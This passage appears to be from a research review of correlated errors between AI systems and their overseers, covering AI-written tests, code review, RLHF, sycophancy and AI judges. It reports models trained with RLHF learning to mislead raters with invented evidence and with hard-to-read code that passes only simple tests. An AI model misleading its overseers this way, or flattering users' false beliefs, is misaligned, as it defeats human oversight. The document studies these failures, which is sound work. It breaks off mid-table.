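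*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, testing 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Among programs with at least one failure, 66% of pairs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than expected by chance. The share was 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have given, or 27% if all three came from the same model, and no combination beat the best single model.

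Some of this overlap arises because certain inputs are hard for every model. The calculation doesn't fully account for this, since it treats all ordinary inputs as equally hard and all edge cases as equally hard. The models were also weaker than today's best, and the stronger ones overlapped less with the others, so better models may overlap less. However, several programs from one strong model still tended to fail together.

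### How one misreading spreads

Suppose a shop accepts returns "up to 30 days after delivery" and means to include day 30. A developer asks an AI model to write the function that checks each return, some tests for it and a short explanation. The model treats day 30 as too late, so the function accepts a return only if `days < 30`.

Next, the model writes the tests. Mistakes are common at boundaries, so it sensibly tests the days on either side of the limit as well as the limit itself. But the expected answers come from the same misreading:

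| Days since delivery | What the shop wants | What the function does | What the test expects | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Pass |
| 30 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |
| 31 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |

The tests run every line of the function, and they all pass. According to the explanation, the function accepts returns made less than 30 days after delivery and passes all tests. A reviewer who reads this first and then checks the code against it will find that the two match. To catch the bug, the reviewer would have to consult the shop's policy and work out what should happen on day 30.

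The test for day 30 should have exposed the bug, but it checks for the wrong result. If another programmer later corrects the function, the test will fail and the correction will look like a mistake.

A tester and a reviewer can come to share the misreading in two ways. If they see only the shop's policy and also exclude day 30, the policy's wording caused the mistake, and hiding the code won't help. If the tester copies the rule from the function, or the reviewer takes it from the explanation, working from the policy alone could prevent the error.

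### Do AI-written tests catch the bugs?

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, isolated the effect of faulty code on the tests that models write. They took 233 real bugs from open-source Java projects and had 11 models write tests from both the faulty and the corrected version of the code. Models given the faulty code wrote significantly more tests that required the wrong behaviour, and fewer that exposed the bug. One function, for example, should have treated two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if the program stored them in different formats. The faulty version treated them as unequal, and a model wrote a test requiring that result.

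Adding a description of the intended behaviour didn't help much while the faulty code was still in the prompt. The models caught more bugs when the researchers removed the code and left only a description that a model had written from it. That worked for the text comparison because the function's purpose was easy to guess. It might not work for the shop, since a description based on `days < 30` could easily repeat the wrong rule.

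Zhao and colleagues used bugs from existing projects rather than bugs the models had introduced. However, they cite a study by He and colleagues of models that alternate between writing code and tests. It found that tests based on earlier faulty code can reinforce the code's flaws.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined faults in code that five models had written. AI-written tests detected at most about 30% of the faults, even with inputs that triggered them and a written description of the correct behaviour. A test that runs such an input should catch the fault if its expected answer is right, so the main problem was probably wrong expected answers, as it was for day 30. To find out whether a model is especially bad at catching its own bugs, researchers would need to compare how well its tests detect faults in its own code and in other models' code.

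AI-written tests can do much better when the correct behaviour is clear. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they detected 20 of 29 real bugs in Python projects, while the projects' existing human-written tests detected five. The comparison was uneven, because the AI-written tests were for bugs being fixed, when someone had already worked out what the code should do, whereas the existing tests were general-purpose.

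### Can programmers spot a wrong test?

A reviewer could check the tests instead of the code, since they are often shorter. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the result). The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

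The hardest example involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion looked reasonable but rejected some correct results when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed that it was wrong.

Written explanations didn't make the programmers more accurate overall, even when the explanations were correct. With incomplete explanations, the programmers were more confident than with none, but less accurate than with complete ones. When ten other programmers thought aloud during the task, they usually read the English text first and then looked for confirmation in the code. That habit would make the shop's bug easy to miss.

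The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models would probably write fewer wrong ones, but the remaining errors might be no easier to spot. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), fuller explanations made 34 participants trust AI reviews more, but the experiment didn't test whether they trusted incorrect reviews.

### Reviewing code with an AI's comments on screen

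In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews, a third without help, a third starting from a GPT-4 review, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted problem.

GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and seem to have found little else. They found only about 14% to 22% of the planted problems GPT-4 had missed, depending on how many of the ones it had mentioned they kept. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians.

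As in the fetal ultrasound study, the issues the AI missed may also have been harder for people working alone to find. But there is other evidence that the AI influenced the developers. Those with GPT-4's reviews reported more issues in total, mostly minor ones, yet they commented on fewer different lines of code (371, compared with 484 for those working alone). They concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed to, so a second developer with the same AI review would probably have added less than one working alone.

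When the supplied review listed every planted problem, developers usually reported them all. They could recognise a real problem once someone pointed it out, so their difficulty was in searching for problems the AI had not mentioned. They didn't save time in either case.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own. Developers may not like that. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred to start with the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues used a model that is now several generations old, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still relies on it when warning against too much trust in AI reviews.

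### OpenAI's critic model

An AI reviewer can still help a lot if it finds many more mistakes than people do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. Most of the training data came from contractors who deliberately added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written.

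McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers for its training. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved.

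The choice of bugs affects the comparison. Contractors planting bugs were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries, which should have put CriticGPT at a disadvantage. A second set contained bugs that human raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code, so it left out bugs that people tended to miss. Neither set measures how many natural bugs would get past both a person and the critic.

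Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but reported fewer imaginary bugs. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. There is little sign that they caught bugs CriticGPT had missed.

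CriticGPT also found mistakes in answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem and a second person reviewed the answer with its critique, the second person substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported one. The critiques may also have persuaded some people to lower a fair rating. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics can remove some human biases while adding new ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings could harm the model trained on them.

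### What has changed since 2024

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, whereas AI agents now review changes to whole projects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests such agents on 584 changes with known defects, and the best systems found about a third of them. Developers can't judge an agent by the quality of its comments alone. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects.

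Those figures may be too low for the newest models, since the systems tested included one built on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. But the benchmark could also make AI reviewers look better than they are. It included only defects that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged a reviewer could reasonably detect, so it may have excluded defects that people can see but AI models tend to miss.

Meanwhile, people seem to be checking each line of code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI, and the rate for changes made with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many review comments per thousand lines as changes overall had in early 2024. Changes made without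 AI received 46% as many, so AI authorship can't be the only reason for the drop. Longer changes could explain part of it.

AI agents are filling some of this gap by reviewing other agents' code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records can't show whether the author and reviewer share blind spots, because they don't identify the models involved or the defects the code actually contained. It suggests planting known defects and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the author with reviewers that use unrelated ones.

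### Compilers, fuzzing and proof

Some checks don't depend on anyone's judgement of the code, so a persuasive explanation can't change their result. A type checker, for example, rejects a program that uses text where it needs a number. It catches many slips, but it has no information about the shop's returns policy, so it accepts both `days < 30` and `days <= 30`. The Rust language has a particularly strict type checker. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 17 Rust programs that entered the main test had passed it, yet two or more of them failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Type checking doesn't catch the circle mistake because the calculation is valid code, even though it calculates the wrong thing.

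Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and is good at finding crashes. It would try day 30, but the shop's function refuses the return for that input rather than crashing, so detecting the error requires another source for the right answer. Nogueira and colleagues used fuzzing to generate extra inputs when choosing their problems, but the correct outputs still came from human-written programs. Engineers sometimes compare two versions of a program instead and investigate only when the outputs differ. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this misses any input on which both versions give the same wrong answer.

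Formal proof is the most powerful of these checks because it can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. But someone must first translate the shop's policy into precise mathematical language. If the translation has the shop accepting a return exactly when `days < 30`, the proof will succeed even though the function is wrong. A reviewer can read the translation but may miss the mistake. The assertions that Kaufman and colleagues tested were small formal specifications of this kind, and programmers accepted about half of the wrong ones.

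Proof is still valuable, because the reviewer only has to check a specification, which may be much shorter than the program. But the reviewer needs to know what the program is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs that broke only the conventions of a particular field. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when flight hours and the number of flights had both reached their limits, although either should have been enough. The reviewers caught some bugs every time and others never, depending on the bug and the model. The tests used only five functions, but people would have the same problem, since a reviewer can't tell that code breaks a convention they don't know. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

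Two people can also write the specification separately. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that did this in a formal language and checked mathematically that the two versions were consistent. For the shop, this check would catch the error if one author included day 30 and the other didn't. If both left it out, the check would pass, and the shop might not discover the bug until a customer tried to return something on day 30.

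## Experiments on training models with human ratings

When people rate a language model's answers during training, their ratings change the model, so the overlap between its errors and theirs can grow as training continues. By contrast, when a code reviewer overlooks a bug, the mistake affects only that program. Classifiers trained on moderators' labels can also inherit mistakes, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model keeps producing new answers, and training favours the ones that raters would probably like best.

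### From ratings to a trained model

After its initial training, a language model continues a text instead of answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an untuned Llama model that completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 by naming George W. Bush, then continues with irrelevant text about the governor of Florida. A model further trained with RLHF and related methods gives only the name.

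Once raters have compared the model's answers, the reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. Developers then adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that it produces more answers with high scores. The usual formula linking scores to choices is:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, for example, A's score should be about 1 point higher. The formula has no term for whether A is true. If most raters prefer a false answer, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give it the higher score.

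### How approval selects for hidden errors

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Fifteen contain visible errors, such as a sum that doesn't add up, which raters miss 5% of the time. Five contain hidden errors, such as an invented detail of an obscure law, which raters miss 90% of the time. On average, the numbers work out like this:

| | Wrong answers | Approved by raters | Approved again by similar raters |
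|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 15 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Hidden errors | 5 | 4.50 | 4.05 |
| Total | 20 | 5.25 | 4.09 |

Raters miss 26% of the errors at first (5.25 of 20). Hidden errors make up 25% of all errors but 86% of those that raters approve. If the model learned to give only approved answers, in the same proportions, similar raters would miss 78% of its remaining errors in a second check.

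The raters are no less careful than before, and the model has improved. If the raters approve every right answer, the model's error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. Most of the errors that raters used to catch no longer occur, so a developer who tracked only the conditional miss rate might wrongly think that oversight had collapsed.

Real training changes how a model behaves as well as filtering its answers. A model penalized for careless sums might also become more careful about obscure laws, which would reduce hidden errors. Or it might learn to present wrong sums in ways that are harder to check, which would turn visible errors into hidden ones.

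The example also assumes that raters approve every right answer. Suppose they reject one in five, perhaps because it sounds unsure, and each round of training scales the share of each type of answer in proportion to its approval rate. Hidden errors then rise from 5% of all answers to 6.5% after one round and 17% after ten, because raters approve them more often than right answers. Whether training leaves hidden errors behind or makes them more common therefore depends on which raters prefer between a wrong answer and a right one.

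### Random noise and systematic error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They analysed an idealised form of RLHF in which:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose that half of a model's answers to a question agree with the user's mistake and half correct it, and that raters prefer the agreeable answers 60% of the time. By the earlier formula, agreement scores about 0.41 points more than correction. With β at 5, training amplifies this mild preference, and agreement rises from 50% to 88% of answers. If raters had preferred correction by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to 12%. If raters preferred agreement 60% of the time but the model already answered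 correctly 99% of the time, agreement would rise from 1% to only 7%.

Random mistakes by raters have a different effect. If every rater knows the right answer but accidentally clicks the wrong button 30% of the time, the right answer still wins 70% of comparisons, so it gets a higher score and training favours it. More ratings make the estimate of that 70% more precise. But if 60% of raters sincerely prefer the wrong answer, more ratings only make the reward model more likely to score that answer higher. Taking a majority vote of three raters makes the wrong answer win slightly more often, because most raters prefer it.

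The bias remained even when Shapira and colleagues assumed unlimited ratings, an assumption that removes sampling noise. With limited ratings, noise can also do harm, because a reward model may learn chance patterns that training then exploits.

The average preference can also be misleading. Suppose raters compare agreeable answers with corrections. In nine out of ten pairings, they choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, but in the tenth, where the agreeable answer is absurd, they choose it only 1% of the time. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds, which determine the scores, slightly favour correction. Raters' strong rejection of a few absurd answers can therefore outweigh their mild bias towards agreement across many others.

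A model can learn a rating error that follows from something it can detect, even if the error differs between raters. For example, it can learn that raters are kinder to long answers, but not that they are harsher before lunch, because nothing in the answer reveals the time of day. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a version of this for simple models whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. These models filter out the errors they can't represent and inherit the rest in full. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the model trained on their labels has an error of 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

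Li and Cai also showed why comparing supervisors with each other doesn't expose a mistake they share. Three raters who score an answer 6, 7 and 8 might be scattered around a true score of 7, or might all be too generous to an answer that deserves 4. The differences between their scores are the same in both cases, and even unlimited unlabelled examples may not settle which is true. Some verified answers can settle it, and relatively few may be enough to choose among a few supervisors, because the number needed depends on the unresolved differences between the supervisors rather than on how complex the student is.

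### What raters reward

Confidence is one thing a model can learn to imitate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write in an assertive or a cautious style. Crowd workers then looked for factual errors in the answers, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves:

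| Style of answer | Crowd workers reported a factual error | Researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Even if every error the crowd workers reported was real, they missed roughly 79% of the errors in ordinary answers, 91% in assertive ones and 43% in cautious ones. Pooling several workers' judgements of each answer didn't prevent these misses. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rates are imprecise. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find.

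A separate group of workers rated the answers' overall quality. Assertive answers tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.68), and cautious answers got the lowest, much like the example in which raters reject some right answers for sounding unsure. Hosking and colleagues also found that factual errors lowered ratings much less than refusals did. Their evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive is weaker, because it comes from comparing models that also differed in other ways.

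Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the answers in 15,000 comparisons that people had made for Anthropic, covering features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user. Agreement was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

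"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A language model wrote persuasive answers supporting each misconception, and the reward model compared them with corrections. It preferred the falsehood 95% of the time when the correction was only a brief remark such as "I don't think that's right." Much of that result may reflect a preference for a full answer over a single line. When the correction explained the facts, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the falsehood 45% of the time.

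Five crowd workers also compared each falsehood with a full correction, without looking anything up. They usually chose the truth, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues had measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true, so the workers tended to make mistakes on the same statements as the model, even though they had never seen its answers. These statements may be hard for both people and models, or both may have learned the misconceptions from the same sources, since models are trained on text in which people repeat them. A few of the hardest statements may also be partly true.

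Training on such preferences made Claude 2 more sycophantic in some ways but not others. It gave more flattering feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes as reinforcement learning went on, though it was already somewhat sycophantic before that training began. When the researchers instead used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell.

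Newer work also suggests that raters' preference for agreement is narrower than these results imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's data and two other sets of human ratings. They used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the gap was only 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Many of the larger gaps involved true claims, where agreeing was right.

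The exceptions matter more for oversight. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's raters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that this would produce more sycophancy, because people with a mistaken belief tend to choose the answer that agrees with it. The three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so this comparison doesn't prove the conjecture. The AI grader, which matched people's labels on about 92% of test cases, could also share some of the raters' misconceptions and mark them as valid claims.

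Even when the average bias is small, training pushes the model in the wrong direction on many prompts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, so an average across all prompts would hide the increase.

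Feedback from a product's own users may be riskier than feedback from paid raters. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that such regressions came from training that gave too much weight to short-term signs of what people like. Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

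### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They could read the passage or run the code, and they earned more for correct judgements.

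For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that the students usually tried a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

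| Task | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The conditional miss rates in the last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Training did change how the models answered. The reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the students tried. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result either.

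A control experiment suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

However, the reward in the reading task was more flawed than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn a higher score.

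Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time with the full passages, a newer language model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was a large part of the problem. They didn't repeat the human judgements, so they can't say whether people would still have accepted more of the remaining errors. That could happen even as accuracy improves, as the example with visible and hidden errors shows.

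The reward model was a poor imitation of the people in Wen and colleagues' study, who could at least consult the passage when it could not. The reading result is therefore better evidence about raters who can't check an answer at all than about ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic because human raters often can't check everything, which is true of some rating work.

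The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has repeated the experiment with the known problems fixed. Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short in that experiment too. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. Even without these faults, a program that passes simple tests but fails harder ones will look correct to raters who try only simple tests.

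### When a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor

People may eventually have to train models on work that they can't judge well. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much more capable model on those labels. They then compared this student with an identical model trained on correct answers:

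performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct training − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the correctly trained model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the correctly trained model. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Training on bad labels can work because the student has already learned a lot about the task, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered and hard to predict, relying on what the student has already learned fits the labels better than any other simple rule. But the student can also learn a pattern in the mistakes if it can detect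 one.

Students that learned to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, the task a reward model performs, recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is discouraging for RLHF, but it doesn't show how well a model can correct human mistakes, because the "correct" labels were themselves human preferences. A student that disagreed with a mistaken rater would have been marked wrong.

Longer training can make a student model copy more of its supervisor's errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed simple image-recognition networks mathematically and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects some of its supervisor's labels early on but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training so long that the student fits the supervisor's errors.

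Burns and colleagues reduced copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In some other settings, the method made little difference or made results worse. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, confirmed that students outperformed weaker supervisors on 21 language datasets. Most of the changes it tried didn't help, and only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

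A student's confidence is useful only if its beliefs are more accurate than its supervisor's. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines cases where supervisors and data share a misleading pattern, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This could help if the student has learned the real pattern from other data, but if it shares the supervisor's misconception, its most confident answers may include the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves is consistent with this.

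Models may find it harder to surpass human supervisors than small-model supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will have read vast amounts of human writing, and so may be very good at predicting human errors. The student models in their experiments had no comparable experience of the small models' errors, so they were less likely to copy them than models may be in RLHF. But human writing also contains many correct answers, which could help a model recognise when a rater has made a mistake. *Trust Functions* (2026) aims to train a student on its supervisor's labels selectively, by learning when to trust them. This matters most when new examples differ from those the supervisor knows, because confidently wrong labels can then badly disrupt the student's learning.

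### Training without relying on raters' opinions

Developers can train a model without raters' opinions when a computer can check the answer. They can run a program on a full set of tests, or run a mathematical proof through a proof checker, and reward the model only if the program or proof passes. Raters' fondness for confident answers then has no effect on the reward. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, accuracy rose when training used true correctness as the reward.

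In their main programming experiment, a computer could check the reward, which was for passing the two easiest tests, but it still favoured programs that passed those tests and were wrong elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues call a bias in this sort of reward a failure of specification. People still write the tests, so a tester who thinks that a shop should refuse returns on day 30 will reward a program for refusing them. No computer check exists for much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether they were right to fall out with a friend.

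For those questions, developers can write down principles and have another model apply them. There is some evidence that plain instructions help. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text that Claude 2's reward model scored, the reward model chose less sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts points for agreeing with a false belief until training no longer increases agreement. This requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the agreement. If the detector shares the raters' misconception, it will not penalize answers that agree with it.

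Principles can also introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for well-meaning values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an AI judge to prefer sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with scoring guides that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen the values because they looked risky. Among values picked at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it, so a developer can't tell from how kind a principle sounds whether it will make a model more or less honest. To find out, the developer needs test cases in which someone has checked the user's claim independently of both the raters and the AI judge.

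## Studies of AI models that check other AI models

AI systems now produce work much faster than people can check it, so companies increasingly use a second AI model as the overseer. *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance checks among the jobs these overseers do. A model is often cheap enough to run on every item, whereas human reviewers may see only a sample.

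The drawback of using one model to check another is that the two may have more in common than a model and a person do. Shi and colleagues found that models' errors overlap more with one another's than with people's. This may be because language models learn from much of the same text, and many go through similar training afterwards.

### Judges that are lenient towards similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They measured resemblance with CAPA, a measure they devised of how far two models' answers agree beyond chance. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions from the MMLU-Pro test, once with a list of options and once without. Nine models then judged the answers written without options, marking each one right or wrong using only their own knowledge. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's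 accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of the questions and a Llama model right on 67%. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If the models were no more accurate without the options, the judge must have accepted at least 51% of the Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 33% of the Llama model's.

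The correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84, partly because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. The larger judges generally showed less bias toward models similar to themselves.

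Shared mistakes can produce this pattern even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Suppose a judge would get 30 of 100 questions wrong and accepts only answers that match its own. Two models each get 40 questions wrong. The first gives the same wrong answer as the judge on all 30 questions that the judge gets wrong, so it scores 90. The second shares only 10 of the judge's errors and scores 50, partly because the judge rejects its right answers to the other 20 questions that the judge gets wrong.

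In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues used models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the key for marking other models. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. An overseer weaker than the model it checks may therefore reject some of that model's correct answers while accepting the mistakes they share.

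### When two models are both wrong

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 14 on Helm.

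Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with an expected 0.3% if every firm ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But when models make the same mistakes, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is more likely to be rejected by the next firm too.

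Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models' errors can easily coincide more often than random choice would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which estimates from the other models how often wrong answers to each question coincide. However, this baseline also hides any misconception that all the models share.

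### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, even after the adjustment for chance agreement. This held on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

Goel and colleagues tested whether stronger models make more similar mistakes because they fail only on very hard questions, which might mislead every model in the same way. They concluded that difficulty wasn't a significant cause. When they graded each question by the share of models that got it wrong, similarity was almost the same at every level of difficulty and only slightly higher on the hardest questions.

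Instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to contribute. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among models without that training, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. Goel and colleagues also compared models with different internal designs. Falcon Mamba uses an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. CAPA scores for models of similar accuracy were:

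| Pair of models | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
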